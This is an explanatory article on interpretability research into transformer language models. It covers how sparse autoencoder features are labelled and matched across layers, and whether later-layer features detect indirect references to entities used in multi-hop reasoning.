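# Layer-specific features and multi-hop reasoning in transformer language models

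## What are features, layers and multi-hop questions?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. One worked example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". The answer depends on Texas, which the prompt never names and identifies only as "the state containing Dallas".

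"Texas" is a direct reference because it names the state, while "the state containing Dallas" is an indirect reference because it identifies the state without naming it. Anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can swap one for the other, but it is less clear whether the internal parts of a language model respond to both in the same way. Interpretability tools break a model's activity into units called features, and researchers often find several features, in different layers, that all seem to fit the label "Texas". One might be active only on the word itself, and another might be active on the description as well.

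### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. After $\ell$ blocks of layers the stream at position $p$ is therefore a plain sum:

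$$x_p^{\ell} = x_p^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_p^{k} + m_p^{k}\right)$$

Here $x_p^0$ is the embedding, $a_p^k$ is what the attention layer of block $k$ added, and $m_p^k$ is what its MLP layer added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 has 96 blocks.

Attention layers move information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, using whatever the stream holds there. In the Dallas prompt, "state" comes before "Dallas", so the model cannot use "Dallas" when it processes "state". Any internal sign that singles out Texas has to appear at "Dallas" or later.

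Depth similarly affects what a component can read from the stream. A component at block 3 gets the embedding plus the outputs of only a few blocks, while one at block 30 also gets the outputs of all the blocks in between.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Most neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, are polysemantic, meaning that each is active on several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. They call this superposition. It causes interference, because one active concept makes others look slightly active too. The interference does little harm as long as each concept is rare, since two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

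The demonstration uses a very small network that compresses a vector $x$ of concept values into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and tries to recover it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With five concepts, two dimensions and dense data, the network learns the two most important concepts and drops the other three. When the concepts are usually zero, it stores extra ones in overlapping directions, and the ReLU with a negative $b$ filters out small amounts of interference. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and according to the paper, it is very unclear how much carries over to real models. If something like this carries over, a concept is a direction spread across many neurons, and examining neurons one by one will not find it.

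### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i}\cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

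The decoder rebuilds the stream as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_{i}$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{dec}_{i}\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

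Each feature thus has two vectors. The encoder vector $W^{enc}_i$ determines which states of the stream activate the feature, and the decoder vector $W^{dec}_i$ is the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Whether a feature covers indirect references is a question about its encoder vector.

On average, fewer than 300 of the features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the stream. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the smallest SAE and searched all preceding layers for the neuron that best matched each one. For 82% of these features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

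A feature often matches one concept, but this is an empirical finding, since the loss has no term for concepts. How finely the features divide concepts depends on how many features the experimenter allows. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature SAE became two in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the largest. SAEs also commonly lack features for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding knowledge.

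Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance. Someone who only wanted to detect Texas could train an ordinary classifier. The paper argues that SAEs are useful because they find concepts nobody thought to specify, which is closer to what we need when we ask what a model computes to get from Dallas to Austin.

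A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it was given. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

### How a feature gets its label

Features have only index numbers after training, so researchers name each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also list the output tokens that a feature directly promotes or suppresses. This list is most useful near the end of the network, where many features promote a particular next word. Features in early layers often activate on particular tokens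 and are also easy to name, while those in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. When there are millions of features, another language model does much of the labelling by comparing high-activation texts with low-activation ones and proposing a description.

This procedure is good for checking specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. To measure specificity, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations fitted the proposed label very well, and weak ones less well. The top examples can't be used to measure sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present, because they include only cases where the feature fired.

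Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature activates on passages similar to those known to activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating passages for a feature, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. In a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages do not explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of new passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of actual real examples.

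The six per cent figure may understate the problem. The test discarded about four fifths of the sampled features before it began, mostly rare ones and ones that failed on shortened text. It also used passages modelled on each feature's known examples. If those examples all contain the word "Texas", the new passages probably will too, leaving indirect references such as "the state containing Dallas" untested. For indirect references, the true rate of misleading labels could be a good deal higher, and we can't estimate it from this experiment.

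One known cause of such holes is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate where a more specific one covers the case. An apparent feature for American cities may therefore exclude New York and Los Angeles. Labels can also be wrong about what kind of thing a feature detects. When Ameisen and colleagues checked a feature on every possible two-digit addition, they found that it detected "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", not "the sum ends in 5" as they had thought. The examples alone had not distinguished the two. Features for entities can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of possible inputs.

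Many of the country features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* fire when a text describes the country as well as when it names it. The paper's California feature is most active on the text after the word "California" rather than on the word itself, which the label "California" doesn't show.

### Hops and bridge entities

A hop is one step from an entity to a related one. The Dallas prompt takes two hops, from Dallas to the state that contains it and then from that state to its capital. Dallas is the source entity, which the prompt names. Texas is the bridge entity, which the model has to supply, and Austin is the answer. Longer chains have more than one bridge. For example, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball" goes from Kobe Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento.

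A model can take these steps in writing or internally. In a chain of thought, it writes them out, first stating that Dallas is in Texas and then naming the capital. Each new token comes from a new forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, so by the second hop the word "Texas" is part of the input and the indirect reference has become a direct one. If the model answers immediately, the bridge entity has to emerge between the first and last layers of a single forward pass.

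A model could also answer correctly without the intermediate Texas step, if it had memorised that "Dallas", "state" and "capital" together go with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and such a shortcut on this prompt.

Answering multi-hop questions without written steps is hard but possible. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly without them. The model has no switch for turning its reasoning off, so the test relied on a workaround. With filler added, in the form of a count from 1 to 300, the scores rose to 60% and 34%. The filler contains no information about the question, but it adds positions at which the layers can run, so "without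 written reasoning" does not necessarily mean "at a single token".

### Ablation, patching and steering

A California feature may be active on a prompt without affecting the answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, researchers change the feature's activation and see whether the answer changes.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to measure its effect. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, *Scaling Monosemanticity* sets each active feature to zero in turn and records how the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changes. The California feature had one of the five largest effects, although it ranked 97th by activation. Ablating it had little effect on a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the state is irrelevant. So at least one feature, in one middle layer, is active on an indirect reference to California and helps produce the answer. The paper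 calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and because it studies only that layer, it doesn't compare the feature with those in earlier or later layers.

Ablating features one by one requires a forward pass for each feature. Attribution is a substitute that takes less computation. It estimates how much one component contributed to another or to the output, here using a linear approximation. In the case studies of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation results.

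Patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run, layer or setting. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland, activated them while the model processed the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Steering strengthens, weakens or reverses a feature to change the model's behaviour. In a well-known example, Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This result concerns the decoder half of the feature. Forcing a feature on shows how it affects the output, but not which references would have activated it.

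Same-entity features are features in different layers whose activity appears to indicate the same person, place or thing. Each is also layer-specific, meaning that it is defined by what it reads at one particular layer. Do different references to an entity activate same-entity features at different depths? Does any such difference matter for multi-hop reasoning, where the prompt describes the bridge entity but doesn't name it? Should attribution treat these features as one feature that recurs or as several features with the same label?

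## How can we tell that features in different layers track the same entity?

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Each training run orders its features arbitrarily, so feature 3,000 at layer 8 has no connection to feature 3,000 at layer 20. If both layers have a Texas feature, researchers have to find the pair and decide what counts as a match.

Most methods for matching features across layers compare the features' weights or activations, because labels can mislead. Features that detect the same thing can have different labels. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found two features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose activations had a correlation of 0.99. Both detected "ria", but one was labelled "words related to a specific geographical location" and the other "the term 'ria'". Similar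 labels can also hide differences. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had difficulty telling thematically similar features apart in public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1.

### Similarity of decoder vectors

The simplest criterion is the cosine similarity between the decoder vector $d_i^A$ of feature $i$ at layer $A$ and the decoder vector $d_j^B$ of feature $j$ at layer $B$:

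$$s(i,j)=\frac{d_i^{A}\cdot d_j^{B}}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert\,\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert}$$

The best match for $i$ is the $j$ with the highest score. The reasoning is that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there by default, so a concept that persists should keep its direction. The method needs only the SAE weights and no text.

Features with similar directions tend to have similar labels. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) scores how similar the labels of matched features are. In GPT-2, the score averages 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with dissimilar ones. The gap is smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where the averages are 0.61 and 0.32. Matching features by direction works less well when the layers are farther apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and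 Circuit Compression* that it works well only for consecutive layers, because SAEs at distant layers learn to reconstruct very different activations.

A more basic problem for indirect references is that decoder matching ignores the encoder vector, which determines what activates a feature. Two features could share a decoder direction for Texas even though one responds only to the name and the other also responds to "the state containing Dallas". In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) compared encoder vectors between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and got poor matches. Decoder vectors alone did about as well as both together. The encoder vectors may differ because the features respond to different references, or only because each feature has to filter out different interference at its layer.

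### Correlation of activations

A second approach runs the same text through both SAEs and checks whether the features are active on the same tokens. With $f_i(t)$ as the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ and $\bar f_i$ as its mean, the Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t \left(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\right)\left(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\right)^2\,\sum_t \left(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\right)^2}}$$

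Balcells and colleagues also use three measures that treat a feature as either on or off. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens that activate the earlier feature and $T_j$ the set that activates the later one, these are

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_j|}$$

Jaccard similarity and on-off correlation reflect what activates a feature, but common cases dominate both measures. Suppose an early feature is active on 1,000 tokens, all of them the name "Texas", and a later feature is active on the same 1,000 plus 50 descriptions of Texas. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.95 and their on-off correlation is about 0.98. The two look like the same feature by either measure, although only the later one responds to indirect references.

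Sufficiency and necessity are more informative here because they are directional. In this example sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0.95, as expected when the later feature is broader. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio, called the Containment Index, to find nested features without labels. But the 50 extra tokens that lower necessity could also be noise, and someone would have to read them to find out. The three on-off measures can also miss weak responses. For these measures, Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active only above 20% of its maximum, so a feature that responded faintly to descriptions would have counted as inactive on them.

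Cao and colleagues replace the single vector with a distribution. They take the $K$ tokens that activate each feature most strongly, look up the model's own activations at those tokens in one common layer, and compute how far one weighted cloud of points would have to move to become the other:

$$\hat D(i,j)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the activations at a top token of each feature, $c$ is the distance between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is how much weight moves from one to the other. The total weight moved from or to each token has to equal its share of the feature's activation. This method outperformed decoder matching for both consecutive and distant layers. It also separated closely related addition features that the other methods confused. But it uses only the strongest activations, so if those are all direct references, it misses indirect ones, just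 as a label does.

### One-to-one matching of whole dictionaries

Nearest-neighbour matching can assign several features to the same partner. SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, instead pairs off two whole dictionaries at once. It looks for the permutation $P$, a one-to-one assignment of features, with the smallest total difference:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_i \lVert d_i^{A}-d_{P(i)}^{B}\rVert^2$$

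The published experiments add the same term for the encoder weights. Activations in the residual stream grow with depth, which would distort a comparison of lengths, so the method first rescales each feature. In these SAEs, a feature is active only above a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Dividing the encoder weights by $\theta_i$ and multiplying the decoder vector by it leaves the SAE's output unchanged but moves the difference in scale to the decoder vectors. This rescaling, called folding, improved the matches.

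In tests of SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer, a language model judged whether the labels of matched features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the share began to rise after layer 10. Starting from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but stayed substantial for about five layers. The early failures may come partly from the SAEs, since the number of active features varied a lot between the early layers, and choosing SAEs with more similar numbers of active features improved the fit.

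A one-to-one rule gives every feature exactly one partner. If an early Texas feature corresponds to two later ones, one for the name and one for descriptions, the rule keeps one link and pairs the other later feature with a different early feature. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one. The judge can't reliably catch the error because it is given only labels.

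### What happens to features from one layer to the next

Balcells and colleagues applied the activation measures to all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer's SAE had 24,576 features, for a total of about 300,000 features and 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They computed the measures on 10 million tokens of text and counted a feature as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose that threshold by having an experimenter judge whether the labels of sample pairs meant the same thing.

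Some features clearly persist. One chain of "panic" features runs from layer 0 to layer 5 with every correlation at 0.96 or above. But when a match required a correlation of 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and in the later layers the figure rose to 80%. This is compatible with the five-layer persistence in Gemma, because the models differ and a correlation of 0.95 is a much stricter test than similar labels.

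A feature that seems to disappear might survive in the part of the residual stream that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers looked there for the old features' directions and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features had split or merged. This check would also have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

Some new features behaved like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia resembled an AND, because it was active almost only when two layer 1 features were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonia. A layer 1 feature for the term "Life" behaved like an OR, because either of two earlier features was enough, one for organisations with "Life" in their names or one for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". A feature for both "Texas" and "the state containing Dallas" would also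 be an OR, but none of the published examples joins a name to a description.

In some other cases, a later feature covered fewer uses than an earlier one with a similar label, instead of gaining indirect references. A layer 2 feature responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related layer 4 feature responded mainly to evidence in court. A general "special" feature at layer 5 led to one at layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

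All of this evidence is correlational. When the researchers removed individual features and measured the effect on the next layer, the effect was larger on average for more similar pairs of features, but the relationship was weak. Removing one feature can also have no effect if another feature is enough to activate the same target.

### Following a feature through the network, and steering along the way

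In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) study where features come from. For each residual-stream feature in Gemma 2 2B, they find the closest decoder vector in the previous layer's residual stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the feature already existed. A close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. Close matches in both the previous residual stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Linking these matches across layers gives a flow graph.

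To check the links, the researchers sampled tokens from four datasets and recorded which matched predecessors were active along with each feature. Features and predecessors with similar directions tended to be active together, although Balcells and colleagues had found decoder similarity unpromising in GPT-2. The most common outcome, however, was that no matched predecessor was active. In a second test, the researchers removed a feature's closest predecessor, which switched the feature off more often than removing a random one of the five closest. When several predecessors were active, they usually had to remove all of them to switch the feature off.

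They then used the flow graphs for steering. To suppress the theme "scientific concepts and entities", they began with ten features, nine of them in layers 18 to 24, and collected related ones from their flow graphs. At each chosen layer they changed the stream $h$ by

$$h\leftarrow h+(r-1)\sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Setting $r=0$ removes the features, and a negative $r$ reverses them. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini scored the continuations for topic and coherence. Steering with the matched features beat steering with only the original ten and depended less on the choice of $r$. Spreading small changes over all layers up to a given one also beat intervening at one layer. This test used one theme and one prompt, and since the flow graphs supplied extra features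 to change, some of the improvement may come from changing more of them.

Amplifying matched features in several layers generally strengthened the themes of anger, mental health, weddings and religion, but it could make the text less coherent.

One flow graph starts from a layer 12 feature labeled "mentions of London and its associated contexts". In earlier work, strongly amplifying this feature had produced text about fashion and design. Tracing the graph backwards leads to features about fashion in the first half of the model, and Laptev and colleagues take this to explain the unexpected text. A chain of close decoder matches can therefore connect a London feature to features that are not about London, so these matches alone can't show that features track the same entity.

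### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single dictionary on all layers avoids matching afterwards. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, train one ordinary SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer and treat each layer's vector as a separate example. A feature then has the same encoder and decoder vectors everywhere, and the researchers can see at which layers it is active. For feature $j$ on token $t$, they turn the activations into a distribution over layers:

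$$P(L=\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{f_j(x_{t}^{\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}f_j(x_{t}^{\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and larger if its activity is spread out.

In Pythia, a family of open models, a feature is often active at just one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. The residual stream carries information forward, so the researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, which mostly did not happen. Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, and the variance in a single feature's active layer averaged 54–88% of the total variance across all features. On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the same feature's variance across tokens.

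A Texas feature that was active in early layers for the name and in late layers for the description would produce this pattern. So would several other things, such as a gradual change in the direction that represents Texas, which would stop the fixed encoder from detecting it. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changing directions by first translating each layer's activations into a form closer to the final layer's. With this correction, the variance across tokens fell and the single-token variance rose, but the overall pattern remained. They did not separate direct from indirect references, though their method could do so on suitable prompts.

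Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, allow the direction to change. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate encoder and decoder vector for every layer, but only one activation per token:

$$f_i(t)=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell}W^{enc,\ell}_{i}\cdot x_t^{\ell}+b_i\right),\qquad \hat x_t^{\ell}=b^{\ell}+\sum_i f_i(t)\,W^{dec,\ell}_{i}$$

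Under this definition, a feature is the same across layers if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. The researchers compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance but still drifted substantially, which is a reason to expect that matching features by decoder direction will miss some real counterparts.

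This kind of crosscoder is a poor test of indirect references because each feature has a single activation shared across layers. Suppose the residual stream identifies "the state containing Dallas" as Texas at layer 20 but not at layer 5. The crosscoder combines evidence from both layers into one number, which hides the difference between them. A feature's decoder vectors vary in length by layer, but those lengths are fixed, so they can't differ between a name and a description. Lindsey and colleagues also describe variants in which each feature reads from only one layer, like the CLT, and these keep the difference visible.

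*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) combines a separate set of features for each layer with training that links them. Training starts at the output and works backwards, and each layer's features are trained to predict the next layer's. A link therefore means that one feature predicts another, but the two may be about different entities. For example, a feature for Dallas might predict a feature for Texas.

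### Unstable features and echoes

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. With 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. A failed match between layers 8 and 20 may therefore come from how the SAEs were trained rather than from a difference between the layers. Matching two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds would show how many failures to expect from training alone.

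The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three language models and compared those trained on less data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, both matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features after 5 million tokens and 83% after 50 million. When they also required both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7, only 2% and 29% of features qualified. Some of the looser matches were plainly wrong, including one between a feature for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code. Because a best match always exists, even when it is poor, a method should report how good the match is.

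Some features depend on the seed more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features are mostly rare ones that respond to particular word forms. A feature that is active only on an uncommon place name could well be unstable, so a dictionary might lack a narrow early feature just because of the seed used to train it.

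The opposite problem is one concept with several real directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, show how this could arise when a model has to store a concept together with its role. Suppose $x$ describes the current token and $y$ the previous one, each as a sparse sum of the same $m$ concept vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$. The model could keep them apart by storing

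$$z=x+Ay$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix that moves the second set of concepts to other directions. If $A$ is random, the vectors $Av_i$ are nearly at right angles to the $v_i$. An SAE trained on $z$ would then probably find $2m$ features, with both $v_i$ and an "echo", $Av_i$, for each concept.

A model might represent "Texas is the current token" and "Texas was the previous token" as separate features with unrelated directions. Decoder matching would then miss the connection, and so would correlation, because the features are active on different tokens. The features could also have different effects, so the best direction for detecting Texas might not be the best one for steering. Attention layers could easily produce such features, since they copy information between positions, but Wattenberg and Viégas call it an open question whether real networks have them.

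### What a match establishes

A decoder match shows that two features contribute to the residual stream in similar directions, and an activation match shows that they are active on mostly the same tokens in a sample of text. Either match makes it more likely that the features concern the same entity, especially when both hold and the similarity is well above that between two SAEs from the same layer. Even then, the features may respond to different references, and features that fail to match may still concern the same entity.

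To test whether a matched pair of features tracks references to the same entity, a researcher would have to vary the wording while keeping the entity fixed. For Texas, the researcher would measure both features on the name and on descriptions such as "the state containing Dallas", at the tokens where the description is complete. Similar descriptions of other states would serve as a control. The studies of matching above did not include this test. Without it, a researcher can reasonably treat a matched pair as candidates for same-entity features, but merging them in an attribution graph is a separate decision.

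## Why might a later feature detect indirect references that an earlier one misses?

A feature's activation depends only on the residual stream at its own layer and token position. If the early layers have not yet connected "the state containing Dallas" with Texas, the stream represents "state" and "Dallas" but not Texas, so a feature whose encoder detects Texas stays inactive. This leads to the depth hypothesis, that a feature can respond only to references that earlier layers have resolved or brought within one step of being resolved. Later features can therefore respond to descriptions that take more steps to work out.

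A text can refer to Texas directly, by name, or indirectly. To resolve "the Lone Star State", the model has to join several tokens and recall what the nickname stands for. For "the state containing Dallas", it has to apply a relation to a city. For "the state containing the city where John F. Kennedy was shot", it has to find Dallas first. Under the hypothesis, Texas features at three depths could respond as shown in the following table, which is invented for illustration and not based on data.

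| Reference | Early feature | Middle feature | Late feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | active | active | active |
| "the Lone Star State" | inactive | active | active |
| "the state containing Dallas" | inactive | active | active |
| "the state containing the city where John F. Kennedy was shot" | inactive | inactive | active |

The hypothesis only limits what a feature can detect, so a late feature might still respond only to the name. Balcells and colleagues found later features in GPT-2 that covered fewer uses than similar earlier ones. A model could also learn a common description as a fixed phrase and resolve it early. The number of steps therefore suggests the order in which references become detectable, but not the specific layers where this happens.

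### What one feature can do in one step

A single feature can do only a little computation. Ameisen and colleagues derived one limit, the parallelogram constraint, while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. A feature computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the stream at the "=" sign is the sum of two terms, one for each number. Then a feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

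The same reasoning applies to a description if the stream at its last token is the sum of a relation term $r$, an entity term $e$ and a remainder $c$ that stays the same. With encoder vector $w$ and bias $b$, the feature's value before the threshold is

$$f(r,e)=w\cdot(r+e+c)+b$$

For any two relations and two entities,

$$f(r_1,e_1)+f(r_2,e_2)=f(r_1,e_2)+f(r_2,e_1)$$

because both sides add up the same terms. If both values on the left exceed the threshold $\theta$, the right side exceeds $2\theta$, so at least one value on the right must exceed $\theta$ too.

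Texas is the state directly west of Louisiana and directly east of New Mexico. Swapping Louisiana and New Mexico in these descriptions gives the state west of New Mexico, which is Arizona, and the state east of Louisiana, which is Mississippi. If a feature adds up a weight for each word and is active on both descriptions of Texas, it must also be active on the description of Arizona or the one of Mississippi. Changing the weights can't prevent this. Reducing the weight on "west" can make the feature inactive on the Arizona description, but "Louisiana" then needs more weight to keep the feature active on the first Texas description, and that increases its activation on the Mississippi description.

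Intermediate features solve the problem. One can detect "west" together with "Louisiana", and another can detect "east" together with "New Mexico". A later Texas feature can then be active whenever either of them is. Ameisen and colleagues found features that combine inputs this way when a model adds numbers, and called them lookup table features. For 36+59, one of them is the "6 plus 9" feature that they had first mislabelled, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Inhibiting the features for either number's final digit suppressed the lookup table features and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact.

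The constraint matters only when the relation and the entity both vary. One feature could respond to "the state containing Dallas", "the state containing Houston" and "the state containing Austin", because swapping the cities never produces a description of another state. Even when both vary, ordinary text can hide the feature's errors. A feature that is active on "the state containing Dallas" and "the state west of Louisiana" must also be active on "the state containing Louisiana" or "the state west of Dallas", neither of which describes Texas. Hardly anyone writes either phrase, so the error would not appear in the feature's top examples.

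Attention loosens the limit further, because the derivation assumes that the entity term is the same vector whichever relation comes with it. An attention head sets its attention weights through a nonlinear comparison of vectors at different positions. If "west" changes which tokens a head attends to, the entity term depends on the relation, so the two sides no longer contain the same terms and the equality fails. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their graphs, so the graphs can't show how often this happens. Some descriptions of Texas therefore need a nonlinear step before a clean Texas feature is possible, but either attention or an MLP could supply it.

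### How early do models recognise names?

Models can recognise a short, famous name in their earliest layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and found a layer 1 feature that responded to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Layer 1 is the first layer in that model with an MLP, so no CLT feature could have appeared earlier. Because the prompt contains Jordan's name, the example doesn't show whether the feature would also respond to a description of him.

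Models seem to need more layers to resolve longer names. *Patchscopes* (2024) introduces a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt to make the model describe what the state contains. The paper examines how a model resolves a name such as "the summer Olympics of 1996". In a worked example, the text generated from later layers reflected more of the surrounding tokens.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied recognition with SAE features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they measured activity at the last token of the name and computed a separation score:

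$$s=\text{share of known entities that activate it}-\text{share of unknown entities that activate it}$$

The best scores rose until about layer 9 of the model's 26 and then levelled off. Features that worked for all four types of entity were also concentrated in the middle layers. Strengthening the main "unknown entity" feature made the chat version of the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities.

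Even for names, some kinds of recognition improve over several layers. But the features Ferrando and colleagues studied detect whether the model knows an entity, not which entity it is. They measured generality across types of entity, and a feature could work for both players and songs while responding only to their names.

### Features that miss relevant text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a preliminary test of how often features miss the concepts in their labels. The researchers took four features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short texts for relevance to each concept. On texts rated 9 or 10 out of 10, the features were mostly inactive. The "brain sciences" feature missed a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature missed one about Angkor Wat.

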